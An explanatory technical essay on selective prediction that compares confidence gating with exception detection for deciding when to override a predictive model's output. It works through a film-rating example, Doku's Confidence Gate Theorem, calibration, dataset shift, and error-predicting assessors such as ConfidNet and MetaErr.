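# Exception detection and confidence gating: two ways to decide when to override a predictive model

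## Residuals, fallbacks and the kinds of distribution shift

A predictive model is sometimes badly wrong, and whoever deploys it has to decide when to override it. For example, a film service might predict how many stars, from one to five, each viewer will give each film, and rank its recommendations by those predictions. Most predictions are within one star of the rating the viewer later gives, but some are off by two. If the service predicts a 3 for a film the viewer would give a 5, the film appears near the bottom of that viewer's list. Because the service does not know the true rating in advance, it has to decide case by case whether to rely on the prediction or replace it with a fallback, such as the film's average rating, a popularity ranking, a human editor, or a larger and slower model.

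The base model is the model that makes the predictions. Confidence gating gives each prediction a confidence score, which is meant to be higher when the prediction is more reliable. The service uses the prediction if the score reaches a threshold, and the fallback otherwise. Exception detection trains a second model, the exception detector, on the base model's past errors to predict which inputs will produce large errors. The service uses the fallback for inputs the detector flags and the base model's prediction for the rest.

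A gate uses the fallback unless there is evidence that the prediction is good, whereas exception detection uses the prediction unless there is evidence that it is bad. This difference matters most when there is hardly any evidence, as with a new film that three people have rated. A gate with a sensible confidence score uses the fallback for that film, but a detector trained on few such films may well let the prediction through.

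Mechanically, though, the strategies are alike: each splits the inputs into two sets, and you can't tell from the split alone which strategy produced it. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) give the general form in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* as a predictor plus a "rejector", a function that decides for each input whether to issue the prediction. A perfect rejector would reject any prediction whose distance from the truth exceeded some tolerance. Real rejectors can only approximate this, because the truth isn't known in advance. Hendrickx and colleagues also separate two reasons for rejecting. The first is ambiguity, which more data of the same sort will not resolve. It arises when similar viewers give the same divisive film either one star or five, or when the base model is too simple to capture what tells them apart. The second is novelty, when an input is unlike the training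 data, such as the first silent film in a catalogue of blockbusters.

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, argues for gates and against exception detectors, but uses "intervene" in two senses. Sometimes it means acting on the model's output, which a gate permits when confidence is high, and sometimes it means stepping in on a predicted exception, which is nearly the opposite. To avoid confusion, "intervene" here means only to replace, correct or review the base model's output. In this sense, a gate leads to intervention when confidence is low, and a detector leads to it when the predicted risk of a large error is high.

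The idea of letting a machine decline to answer goes back to C. K. Chow. In 1957, at the Burroughs Corporation, Chow worked out the best design for a machine that reads printed characters on cheques and may reject a character if the signal is too ambiguous. The design assigns a penalty to each outcome, highest for a misreading, lower for a rejection and lowest for a correct reading. Chow's second paper, written at IBM in 1970, gives a simple rule, which is to reject a character when the probability of its most likely reading falls below 1 − *t*, where *t* is the penalty for a rejection on a scale from 0 (a correct reading) to 1 (an error). If the penalty for sending a cheque to a clerk is a tenth of the penalty for misreading it, *t* is 0.1, and the machine should reject any character whose most likely reading has a probability below 90%. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*,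 reprinted both papers. Chow's rule is effectively a confidence gate, and Chow acknowledged that it also sends the clerk some characters that the machine would have read correctly.

### Ten ratings

The numbers in this table are made up, but they are enough to define the relevant quantities. Suppose the ten ratings are held out, so neither the base model nor the detector was trained on them.

| Case | Predicted | True | Residual | Confidence score | Detector score |
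|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | 4 | −0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 3.8 | 4 | +0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C | 4.6 | 5 | +0.4 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| D | 3.9 | 2 | −1.9 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| E | 3.3 | 3 | −0.3 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| F | 2.7 | 2 | −0.7 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| G | 3.5 | 4 | +0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| H | 3.0 | 5 | +2.0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| I | 3.2 | 4 | +0.8 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| J | 2.9 | 2 | −0.9 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The residual is the true rating minus the prediction, and its absolute value is the size of the error. An exception is a case whose error is larger than a fixed cutoff. Doku sets the cutoff at the 95th percentile of the errors on the training data, so 5% of the training cases are exceptions. The example here uses a cutoff of 1.5 stars, which makes D and H exceptions and counts the other eight predictions as correct. This is lenient toward predictions like J's, but star ratings need some tolerance because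 a prediction of 4.1 would otherwise count as wrong when the true rating is 4.

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the service uses the base model's prediction, and selective accuracy is the accuracy on those inputs. With the gate's threshold at 0.5, the service uses the predictions for A to G, so coverage is 70%. Six of the seven are correct, so selective accuracy is 86%, compared with 80% for using all ten. Selective risk, the average error on the covered inputs, also falls, from 0.78 to 0.59 stars. Doku's film experiment uses root-mean-square error, which squares the errors before averaging and so gives a two-star error more weight. In the table it falls from 1.00 to 0.82. I and J go to the fallback although both predictions were within a star, which is another case of Chow's tradeoff between avoiding errors and rejecting correct predictions.

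Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers selective accuracy to 75%, because D, a confident mistake, is one of the four ratings still covered. A threshold of 0.85 excludes D and raises selective accuracy to 100%, but covers only three ratings. A stricter gate can therefore raise or lower selective accuracy, depending on how high the mistakes' confidence scores are.

For the detector, flag every case with a score of 0.5 or more. This catches H, misses D and raises a false alarm on J. Coverage is 80% and selective accuracy is seven out of eight, or 88%. That looks slightly better than the gate's 86%, but the coverage differs, and such comparisons mean little unless it is the same. At 80% coverage the gate keeps A to H and gets six of eight right. (The detector's lead is an accident of invented numbers.)

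Flags depend on where one puts the cut, so a common way to grade the detector's scores is AUC (area under the curve), which needs no cut. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen exception gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary case. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Two exceptions and eight ordinary cases make sixteen pairs. H outscores all eight ordinary cases and D outscores four of them (A, B, C and G), so the AUC is 12/16, or 0.75. An exception ought to have lower confidence than an ordinary case, so the AUC for the confidence score counts the pairs where it does. D has lower confidence than three ordinary cases and H than six, which gives 9/16, or 0.56.

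These figures would mean little if they were computed on training data. Fitting pulls a model's predictions towards the ratings it learns from, so its errors on those ratings are usually smaller than its errors on new ones. Peter Lachenbruch and Ray Mickey measured this effect in a 1968 paper that Agrawala also reprinted. They simulated 288 samples in which they could work out each classifier's true error rate. In 88 of them, testing the classifier on its own training data gave an estimate that was off by more than 20 percentage points. Two methods based on leaving out each case in turn and refitting were that far off in about 40. With an exception detector, two models can overfit, because the detector is itself trained on another model's errors.

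### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two ways, which people often confuse. It is calibrated if it matches how often predictions are correct, so that 90% of predictions with a score of 0.9 are correct. It ranks well if wrong predictions get lower scores than correct ones.

Neither calibration nor separation implies the other. If all ten ratings get a score of 0.8 and eight are correct, the scores are calibrated, but no threshold can separate the correct predictions from the two exceptions. If the eight correct predictions instead score 0.02 and the two exceptions score 0.01, the scores are badly calibrated, but a gate with a threshold between those values separates the two groups perfectly.

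Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a gate's selective accuracy falls short of what a perfect ranking would give. If the base model is correct on a share *a* of all inputs, a perfect ranking gives 100% selective accuracy at any coverage up to *a*. At higher coverage, it gives *a* divided by the coverage. In the table, *a* is 0.8, so a perfect ranking would give 100% at 70% coverage. The gate gave 86%, a gap of 14 percentage points.

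Recalibrating the scores does little to close this gap. If the adjustment keeps the scores in the same order, the same predictions pass at any given coverage. For example, squaring every confidence score in the table and moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 would still let A to G pass. Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes. This standard recalibration method divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which can reorder cases slightly. It consistently improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the cases, shrank the gap the most.

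How much calibration matters depends on how the threshold is set. If the service has editors for a fifth of its ratings and sends them the lowest-scoring fifth, only the ranking matters. Chow's rule also needs calibration, because it compares a probability with a cost. If readings with a score of 0.9 are correct only 70% of the time, the machine passes cheques that should have gone to the clerk. Doku recommends gating on calibrated confidence, but Doku's theorem is about whether selective accuracy rises with the threshold, which is a question of ranking. AUC does not measure calibration.

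### Three kinds of shift

So far we have assumed that future ratings will resemble the held-out ones. Doku's main complaint about exception detectors is that they get much worse when this assumption fails, which can happen in different ways.

Let *x* be what the service knows about a viewer and a film, and *y* the rating. The data follow a joint distribution P(*x*, *y*), which factors as P(*y*|*x*)P(*x*) or as P(*x*|*y*)P(*y*). *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any difference in the joint distribution between training and use. The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

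In covariate shift, P(*x*) changes but P(*y*|*x*) does not. For example, a film service used mostly by students might open to pensioners. Many more of its inputs would then pair a seventy-year-old with a 1950s western, but seventy-year-olds would still rate westerns the same way as the few in the training data did.

In label shift, P(*y*) changes but P(*x*|*y*) does not. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this prior probability shift and confine it to problems where *y* causes *x*, as a disease causes symptoms. Inferring film ratings from the viewing log fits this definition, because disliking a film makes people switch it off. If the service buys a batch of bad films, one-star ratings become more common, but the viewers who give them still stop watching after twenty minutes.

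In concept shift, P(*y*|*x*) changes but P(*x*) does not. The same kinds of viewers watch the same films but rate them differently, for example because a comedy they once found funny now embarrasses them. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that this can happen where classes depend on a frame of reference. Star ratings depend on one, because a 4 means good compared with whatever else the viewer has been watching.

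The remedies differ in whether they need new labels. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes the standard ones. For covariate shift, one can retrain with extra weight on the training cases that resemble the new inputs. This requires no new ratings, but it fails for inputs that had no chance of appearing in training. For label shift, one can estimate the new class proportions from the classifier's outputs and its known pattern of confusions, again without new labels. Concept shift has no comparable remedy without new labels. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls it perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, since P(*y*|*x*) is what a supervised model estimates. In the textbook's example, every cat becomes a dog overnight and every dog a cat, but the pictures stay the same, so they can't reveal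 the change. Similarly, if viewers' tastes flip and nothing else changes, no score computed from *x* alone will register it, whether it comes from a gate or a detector, so someone has to collect new ratings.

Researchers do not always use these labels consistently, and the categories can overlap. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that defines covariate shift as a change in P(*y*|*x*), which is nearly the opposite of the usual meaning. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that a single change can satisfy the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift, unless one adds the condition that P(*x*|*y*) must also change under covariate shift. P(*x*) and P(*y*|*x*) can also change together, a combination that Moreno-Torres and colleagues in 2012 considered impossible to solve. This can easily happen over time. After a year, the film service has new viewers,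 and the tastes of its old viewers have changed. An experiment that trains on early ratings and tests on later ones, as one of Doku's does, can therefore contain both changes, and one cannot tell from a drop in performance alone which change caused it.

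## Confidence gating and when a higher threshold helps

A stricter gate can do harm even when new data look just like the old. In the ten ratings above, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 did harm because it discarded three correct predictions (E, F and G) and kept a wrong one (D). Doku's theorem gives the exact condition under which this cannot happen.

### The Confidence Gate Theorem

SA(*t*) is the selective accuracy at threshold *t*. The theorem is that SA(*t*) never falls as *t* rises if and only if no band of confidence scores is more accurate than everything above it. Doku calls this condition C2, or "no inversion zones". E, F and G formed an inversion zone, with 100% accuracy inside the band and 75% above it.

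The proof is short. Take two thresholds, *u* and a higher one *v*. The inputs that pass at *u* are those that also pass at *v*, plus those in the band between. Let *w* be the share that also pass at *v*, and let *B* be the accuracy inside the band. By the law of total expectation, an overall average is the weighted average of its parts:

SA(*u*) = *w* · SA(*v*) + (1 − *w*) · *B*

Rearranging gives

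SA(*v*) − SA(*u*) = (1 − *w*) · (SA(*v*) − *B*)

So raising the threshold from *u* to *v* lowers selective accuracy exactly when *B* is greater than SA(*v*), meaning that predictions in the band are more accurate on average than those above it. If no band meets this condition, raising the threshold never lowers selective accuracy.

Here is a made-up case with three bands:

| Confidence band | Share of inputs | Accuracy in the band | Selective accuracy using this band and those above |
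|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Middle | 40% | 0.90 | 0.857 |
| High | 30% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Dropping the low band helps. Dropping the middle band as well undoes most of the gain.

Doku also gives a stronger condition, C1, on individual inputs. Whenever one input has a higher confidence score than another, its prediction must be at least as likely to be correct. If C1 holds, every prediction above a band is at least as likely to be correct as every prediction inside it, so average accuracy is at least as high above the band as inside it, and C2 follows.

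The converse is false, because selective accuracy can rise with the threshold even when C1 fails. The misranked inputs in Doku's counterexample have probability zero, but they can also be a large share of all inputs. Suppose four bands of equal size, ordered from lowest to highest confidence, have accuracies of 0.50, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.95. C1 fails because the second band is more accurate than the third, and those two bands hold half of all inputs. Selective accuracy still rises at every step, from 0.725 to 0.80, 0.825 and 0.95, because the top band keeps the average accuracy of the top two bands above that of the second band.

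Neither condition guarantees a useful gate. A score that is the same for every input satisfies both. A random score satisfies C2, apart from sampling noise, because every band is then as accurate as everything above it. In both cases, selective accuracy never falls because it is constant. An older condition rules out both scores. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) calls an uncertainty score "proper" if an input with a lower expected loss always gets a lower score. This is C1, except that two inputs with different risks cannot share a score. The paper proves that a proper score is enough to build an optimal gate for a given model, whether the aim is to minimise total cost, maximise coverage under a cap on selective risk, or minimise selective risk at a given coverage.

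C2 is so close to the theorem's conclusion that it is fair to ask what the theorem adds. Doku grants that the conditions are "straightforward" and places their value in the check they suggest, which is to sort labelled held-out cases into confidence bands and look for inversions. One could also use those cases to plot selective accuracy at every threshold and see whether it falls, but the bands show where the problem is. In the three-band example, the score puts the middle and high bands in the wrong order. One can then treat the two bands as one, which fixes coverage at 70%, or look for a score that orders them correctly. Recalibration won't help if it keeps the scores in the same order.

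The checks can also miss failures. For C1, Doku recommends checking the rank correlation between confidence and correctness. In the three-band example, that correlation is clearly positive, at about 0.19, even though both conditions fail. Merging the middle and high bands would also hide the inversion.

A service that uses one fixed threshold doesn't need C2. It only needs the predictions above that threshold to be more accurate than those below it. C2 matters to someone who wants to change the threshold without measuring again. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) doesn't require C2. Its method picks the smallest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted predictions below a target, and allows for the possibility that a higher threshold might be worse.

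### What confidence scores measure

Whether a score satisfies C2 depends largely on what it measures. For classifiers, the usual score is the probability the model assigns to its most likely class, the quantity in Chow's rule. No other score does better if the model's probabilities are right, as Cattelan and Silva (2023) note in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, but often they aren't. Cattelan and Silva tested 84 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL, had an error rate that stayed above 5% at every coverage and, at low coverage, rose as the gate became stricter. Without changing the network, they rescaled its raw outputs for each image to a common overall size and used the largest as the score. The error rate then no longer rose at low coverage, and the network could reach a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage. The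 top probability had ordered the images poorly even though the raw outputs contained the information needed to order them better.

A model that predicts a rating as a single number, such as 3.9 stars, has no top probability to use as a confidence score. In *Estimating and evaluating the uncertainty of rating predictions and top-n recommendations*, Coscrato and Bridge (2023) describe how to get one by training a separate model for each possible rating and turning the outputs into probabilities. A score that takes much less computation is the number of ratings a film already has. It measures how much data the model had to learn from, but Coscrato and Bridge point out its weaknesses. It ignores the base model, so replacing a bad model with a good one changes none of the scores. It is also the same for every viewer, regardless of what they have watched. Two films can have the same number of ratings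 even though viewers agree about one and disagree about the other. And a new film by a famous director may be a safe recommendation before anyone has rated it.

Doku calls uncertainty "structural" when it comes from having too few observations, and "contextual" when it comes from circumstances the model has no data on, such as a change of taste. A count of observations can reflect only structural uncertainty, which fits Doku's film experiment, where counts worked for new viewers and films but not for later ratings.

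Ensemble disagreement estimates uncertainty from the spread of predictions among several models that differ only in their random starting points. The spread shows how much a prediction depends on randomness in training. It leaves out the variation that comes from which data the models were trained on, although in the experiments of *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) training randomness was the larger of the two sources. It also doesn't reflect errors that all the models share. In a synthetic example in *Position* (2025), disagreement stayed low where all the models were biased in the same direction. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a similar failure on graph data, with models that continued to agree where their errors grew.

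Disagreement also misses uncertainty that the models share. If five classifiers all put the probability of a class at 50%, they agree perfectly, but their prediction is no better than a coin toss. The entropy of their averaged prediction, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, is then at its maximum. This entropy equals the average entropy of the individual models plus their disagreement, so ranking by disagreement alone ignores the first part. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated reviewers who could check a tenth of a classifier's decisions. Disagreement alone caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the errors than entropy did. Their data were simulated, and real ensembles may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to treat "use an ensemble" as complete advice. Rabanser and Papernot got their improvement from averaging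 the networks' predictions, not from disagreement alone.

One can ask a language model for a confidence score. The AI agent in *PULSE* (2026) uses passively collected sensor data to predict, among other things, whether cancer survivors want to regulate their emotions. Across four bands of increasing stated confidence, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the yes and no cases) rose from 65.5% to 70.8%, 81.6% and 92.2%. The lowest band had only 55 cases, but a gate requires only that accuracy increase with confidence.

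### Tests on hospital and shopping data

Doku's best evidence for gating comes from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. The base model assigns 10,000 hospital encounters to 12 care pathways, groupings that an algorithm found in the data. The confidence score combines the gap between the two most probable pathways with the share of relevant evidence present in the record. Doku did not introduce any shift into this data.

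| Coverage | Threshold | Accuracy with Doku's score | Accuracy with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| 84% | 0.2 | 38.7% | 41% |
| 23% | 0.4 | 64.3% | 100% |
| 8% | 0.6 | 86.4% | 100% |
| 3% | 0.8 | 93.0% | 100% |
| 0.9% | 0.95 | 98.6% | 100% |

Accuracy rises at every step, and Doku's separate check with five confidence bands also found no band less accurate than the one below it. The last row covers about 90 encounters, with one or two errors, so the true accuracy there could easily be nearer 95%.

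The last column shows that the gate still ranks predictions poorly, even though accuracy rises. At 23% coverage, it falls 36 percentage points short of a perfect ranking. At a threshold of 0.6, it accepts about 800 encounters and sends roughly 2,800 correct predictions to manual review along with the wrong ones.

Doku attributes the smooth rise to structural uncertainty, but there is little direct evidence for this. Measures of data density explain 2.4% of the variation in confidence, and demographic and admission features 0.7%. Doku concedes that the main evidence is the rising curve itself, so it would be circular to use MIMIC-IV as evidence that structural uncertainty produces rising curves.

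Raising the threshold can also increase accuracy overall while reducing it within a group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested gates on five image and text datasets. Average accuracy rose in all five as coverage fell. But on CelebA, where the task was to predict hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy fell in the group where the model was already least accurate. Gender correlates with hair colour in these photographs, and a model that relies on that correlation can be most confident where it is misleading. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, accuracy rose in every group, but by different amounts. Cutting average coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. C2 should therefore be checked within any group that matters, as well as overall.

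Doku's remaining tests without deliberate shift use online shopping and advertising sessions, sorted into tiers by confidence score. In these tests, "accuracy" means the conversion rate, the share of sessions that end in a purchase or similar outcome.

On Yoochoose, the rate rises from 1.73% in the low tier to 3.40% in the middle and 11.57% at the top. On Criteo, it rises from 4.79% to 7.56% and 14.48%. An earlier, hand-tuned score on Criteo had produced an inversion, with 9.31% in the low tier and 6.92% in the middle. Doku replaced it with a logistic regression on the same features, and the inversion went away. This is the same lesson as with EfficientNet-V2-XL, that an inversion may come from the score and not from the data. (Strictly, C2 compares the low tier with the middle and high tiers together. If the high tier converted well enough, the hand-tuned score broke C1 but not C2.)

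The 20,000 RetailRocket sessions effectively fall into only two tiers. The upper tier covers 80% of sessions and converts at 4.4%, against 0.9% for the rest. A gate that keeps the upper tier raises the conversion rate only from 3.7% to 4.4%, although Doku stresses the almost fivefold difference between the tiers. Sorting sessions by length instead gives a top tier that covers 30% of sessions, converts at 10.24% and includes about 83% of all buyers.

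All three shopping tests measure how often sessions end in a purchase, not how often the model's predictions are correct. The Criteo and Yoochoose scores are predicted probabilities of conversion, and Doku trained the RetailRocket score to maximise the likelihood of conversion. The tests therefore show that a purchase score ranks buyers above non-buyers, but not that a gate finds the model's errors. On Criteo, measuring correct predictions instead of purchases reverses the result. Few sessions convert even in the top tier, so the natural yes-or-no prediction for nearly every session is "no purchase". That prediction is right for 95.2% of sessions in the low tier, 92.4% in the middle and 85.5% in the high tier, so a gate that used this score as confidence would keep the least reliable predictions.

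## Exception detection and what it predicts

The Criteo score failed as a measure of confidence because its training did not involve the base model's errors. An exception detector learns directly from such errors, so what it learns depends on which errors its developers collect and how they turn those errors into training labels.

### The recipe

For the film service, the recipe has seven steps:

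1. Fit the base model on past ratings.
2. Use it to predict a separate set of past ratings, and compute the residuals.
3. Choose a cutoff for the size of the error. A percentile, like Doku's, gives the same share of exceptions however good the base model is. With a cutoff in stars, a better model has fewer exceptions.
4. Label the exceptions 1 and all other cases 0.
5. Train a classifier to predict the label from what the service knows before the viewer rates the film. Doku uses a logistic regression on the predicted rating, its square and counts of past ratings.
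6. Choose an alarm level, the predicted probability at which the detector flags a case.
7. Use the fallback for flagged cases.

Because exceptions are rare, the usual classification threshold of 0.5 could flag nothing. If only 5% of cases are exceptions, a well-calibrated detector may never give any case a probability above 50%. It makes more sense to set the threshold from costs, as Chow's rule does. If a review costs a tenth as much as a missed exception, flagging is worthwhile above a probability of 10%, provided the review fixes the error.

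Because exceptions are rare, most alarms can also be false even when the detector is fairly good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 ratings are exceptions, and the detector catches 60% of them but wrongly flags 10% of ordinary cases. It catches 30 exceptions and raises 95 false alarms, so only 24% of its flags are right.

### Which residuals to train on

The second step uses a separate set of ratings because residuals on the base model's own training data can be badly misleading. For example, if the base model copies the most similar rating in its training data, the most similar rating for a training case is the case itself. Every residual is then zero, and the detector has no exceptions to learn from.

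Doku's model describes each film by ten fitted numbers. If a film has only three ratings, ten numbers can fit them almost exactly, so the residuals may be smallest for the films the model has the least data on. A detector trained on those residuals could wrongly learn that the model's predictions are reliable for obscure films. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, warn that training on in-sample errors generally leads to underestimates of uncertainty. Doku takes the exception labels from training-set residuals, so the film experiment could have this problem.

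The simplest remedy is to use two datasets, one for each model, as *Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2022) recommends for predicting the errors of a model that scores translations. If ratings are too scarce for that, one can split them into five parts, fit the base model on four, record its errors on the fifth, and repeat until every rating has an out-of-sample residual. *When Should a Satellite Estimate Be Changed?* (2026) does something similar for neural networks that correct satellite estimates of evaporation from land. It uses predictions on held-out groups to train the rules that decide when to apply a correction, then refits the networks on all the training data. The refit gives the networks more data, but it also means the rules were trained on the errors of slightly different networks.

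### What a yes-or-no label discards

The exception label records only whether an error was larger than the cutoff. Among the ten ratings, D and H get the same label, although the base model overrated one by 1.9 stars and underrated the other by 2.0. The prediction for J was off by 0.9 stars, but it gets the same label as predictions that were almost exactly right.

This can change which inputs look riskiest. Consider two new inputs, A and B (unrelated to the cases in the table), whose residuals follow normal distributions. For input A, the base model is right on average, but the residuals have a standard deviation of 1 star. For input B, the prediction is 1 star too low on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If *b* is the average residual and *σ* the standard deviation, then

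expected squared residual = *σ*² + *b*²

which is 1.00 for A and 1.25 for B.

With a cutoff of 2 stars, A's residual exceeds the cutoff when it is more than two standard deviations from zero in either direction, which happens 4.6% of the time. B's residual exceeds it when it is more than two standard deviations above its average, which happens 2.3% of the time. B's residual almost never falls below −2, because that is six standard deviations below its average.

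| Quantity | Input A | Input B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an exception, cutoff 2 | 4.6% | 2.3% | A |
| Probability of an exception, cutoff 1.5 | 13.4% | 15.9% | B |
| Average absolute residual | 0.80 | 1.01 | B |
| Average squared residual | 1.00 | 1.25 | B |
| Average signed residual | 0 | +1.00 | B |

So even a perfect exception detector would rank A first with one cutoff and B first with another. Putting A first is right if only misses of more than two stars matter, but probably not if smaller misses also do harm.

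Adding a star to B's prediction cuts the expected squared residual from 1.25 to 0.25. No adjustment to A's prediction helps, because the base model already predicts the average and the rest is noise, at least given what the service knows. With a cutoff of 2, the detector therefore prioritizes A, even though a better model of the same data could not improve A's prediction.

To deal with this, Lahlou and colleagues train a model to predict the expected error and then subtract an estimate of the noise. The difference, the excess risk, is 0 for A and 1.00 for B. The noise can be hard to estimate. Biologists can estimate it by repeating an assay and observing several outcomes for the same input, but viewers rarely give a film several independent ratings. Without a noise estimate, Lahlou and colleagues use the expected error itself as a conservative substitute, which again fails to separate A from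 B.

Another option is to predict the signed residual and use it as a correction. *Black-Box Assisted Regression* (2026) fits a model to the signed residuals, adds its output to the base prediction, and keeps the correction only if it lowers the squared error on validation data. The check is needed because residuals mix recoverable structure with noise, and a flexible corrector can make predictions worse by fitting the noise (*Robust Residual Correction via Selective Deployment for Time Series Forecasting*, 2025). For input A, any nonzero correction would make predictions worse in this way.

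### Choosing a target

An exception detector is one kind of assessor, a separate model that predicts how well a base model will score on a given input. An assessor doesn't need the base model's output, so it can run first and avoid wasting computation on a prediction nobody will use. It can also take a description of the base model as an input, which lets one assessor cover many base models.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, tested whether an assessor should train on the error one cares about or on some other version of it. For regression, they used ten datasets on subjects from house prices to Parkinson's disease. On each, they trained 255 configurations of tree-based models on 70% of the data and recorded the errors on the other 30%. They divided those errors into training and test sets for the assessors, keeping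 all errors on the same instance together so that an assessor could not do well by remembering which instances were hard for other base models.

They compared absolute, squared and logistic error, along with a signed version of each. Logistic error approaches 1 without reaching it as errors grow. It is 0.5 for an error of average size, 0.8 for one twice as large and 0.98 for one four times as large. With squared error, an error four times the average counts sixteen times as much as an average one.

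Assessors trained to predict logistic error usually predicted squared error better than assessors trained on squared error itself. With boosted decision trees as assessors, the logistic target's wins minus losses over the ten datasets came to +8 for predicting squared error and +3 for predicting absolute error. These scores overstate the advantage, since the differences in rank correlation were small.

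Signed targets did badly at predicting the size of errors, so the signed residual is the wrong target for deciding how much to trust a prediction, even though it is the right one for correcting it. Training on signed squared error to predict squared error lost on nine datasets and tied on one, and the plain signed residual lost to the absolute residual on all ten. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that an assessor trained on signed errors predicts values close to zero and so underestimates the size of the error. In the extreme case, input A, the signed residuals average 0, so a perfect predictor of that average would output 0 even though the average absolute error is 0.80.

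Their explanation for the success of logistic error is that the largest residuals are often noise, and squaring lets a few of them dominate training. They didn't test a yes-or-no label, but the exception label, like logistic error, treats all very large errors alike. If flattening large errors helps, the main weakness of the exception label may be that it also treats all errors below the cutoff alike. This evidence is indirect, and the experiment doesn't test assessors on shifted data.

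### From ConfidNet to MetaErr

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) introduced ConfidNet, a small network that estimates an image classifier's reliability from its internal features. ConfidNet's target is the probability the classifier gives to the true class, and the paper compares this target directly with a yes-or-no label. If the probability is above one half, the classifier must be right, since no other class can have a higher one. If it is below 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes, the classifier must be wrong. In between, it could be either. The true class is unknown when the classifier is in use, so ConfidNet has to predict this probability from the image.

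Corbière and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve for errors, which is higher when a detector catches more errors with fewer false alarms. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier's top probability scored 45.4%, a version of ConfidNet trained on right-or-wrong labels scored 48.0%, and the standard version, trained on a graded target, scored 49.9%. On CamVid, a set of road scenes, the corresponding scores were 48.5%, 49.0% and 50.5%. Training on the labels was therefore enough to improve on the top probability on both datasets, but training on the graded target worked better. Corbière and colleagues think the graded target helps most when the classifier makes few errors, because it also carries information about correct predictions.

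ConfidNet is also a counterexample to the advice about held-out data. When Corbière and colleagues trained it on a held-out tenth of the data instead of the classifier's own training set, its score fell on five of six tests. The largest fall, from 57% to 33%, was on handwritten digits, where the classifier was over 97% accurate and the small held-out set therefore contained few errors. The score rose slightly on CIFAR-100, where the classifier was 96% accurate on its training data and 66% on held-out data. Held-out data is only useful if it contains enough errors, which is a reason to rotate the held-out part through the whole dataset.

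In *MetaErr*, Totakura and Chakraborty (2026) return to the right-or-wrong label, training a second network to predict whether the base model is correct. This network is trained on a held-out set and takes only the image as input, so it can be used even when the base model's internals are hidden. They report that it ranks predictions better than the base model's top probability at most levels of coverage, and that averaging the two scores is usually better still.

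Those results can't all be right. The base model is 64.1% accurate on CIFAR-10, so if both scores rank that model's predictions, accuracy at 70% coverage can be at most 64.1/0.7, or 91.5%. MetaErr alone reaches 91.5%, and the averaged score reaches 92.5%. The averaged score also exceeds the limit at 80% and 90% coverage, and on both of the other datasets. MetaErr alone almost exactly matches the limit nearly everywhere, which would mean it detects another network's mistakes almost perfectly, but a fault in the evaluation seems much more likely.

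A separate experiment had more modest results. The base model guessed labels for unlabelled images, and MetaErr picked the guesses most likely to be correct to add to the training data. With 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images to start from, final accuracy was 47.4%, compared with 45.6% for the best rival method. With 500, there was no real difference. Totakura and Chakraborty also propose using absolute error as the target for regression, but do not test it.

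### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

Outlier detection, often called out-of-distribution detection, flags novel inputs, whether or not the base model gets them wrong. The first silent film in the catalogue is an outlier, but the model may predict its rating well for a viewer who gives nearly everything a 4. The model may also be two stars off on a popular comedy, which is not an outlier, if the viewer dislikes its lead actor.

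*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows both kinds of mismatch with image classifiers. In one example, brightening the CIFAR-10 photographs lowered accuracy from 94% to 80%, so a detector that flagged every brightened image would raise four false alarms for each error it caught. There is also no obvious level of brightness at which a photograph becomes an outlier.

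They then asked how many errors a perfect outlier detector would catch. In 54 combinations of data and network, they mixed ordinary test images with images from classes the network had never seen, distorted images, or images deliberately altered to fool the network. Because they knew which images were unusual, they could simulate a detector that flagged all of those and none of the ordinary ones. When the unusual images came from unseen classes, this detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in most combinations, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary images. It missed more when the unusual images were distorted or altered.

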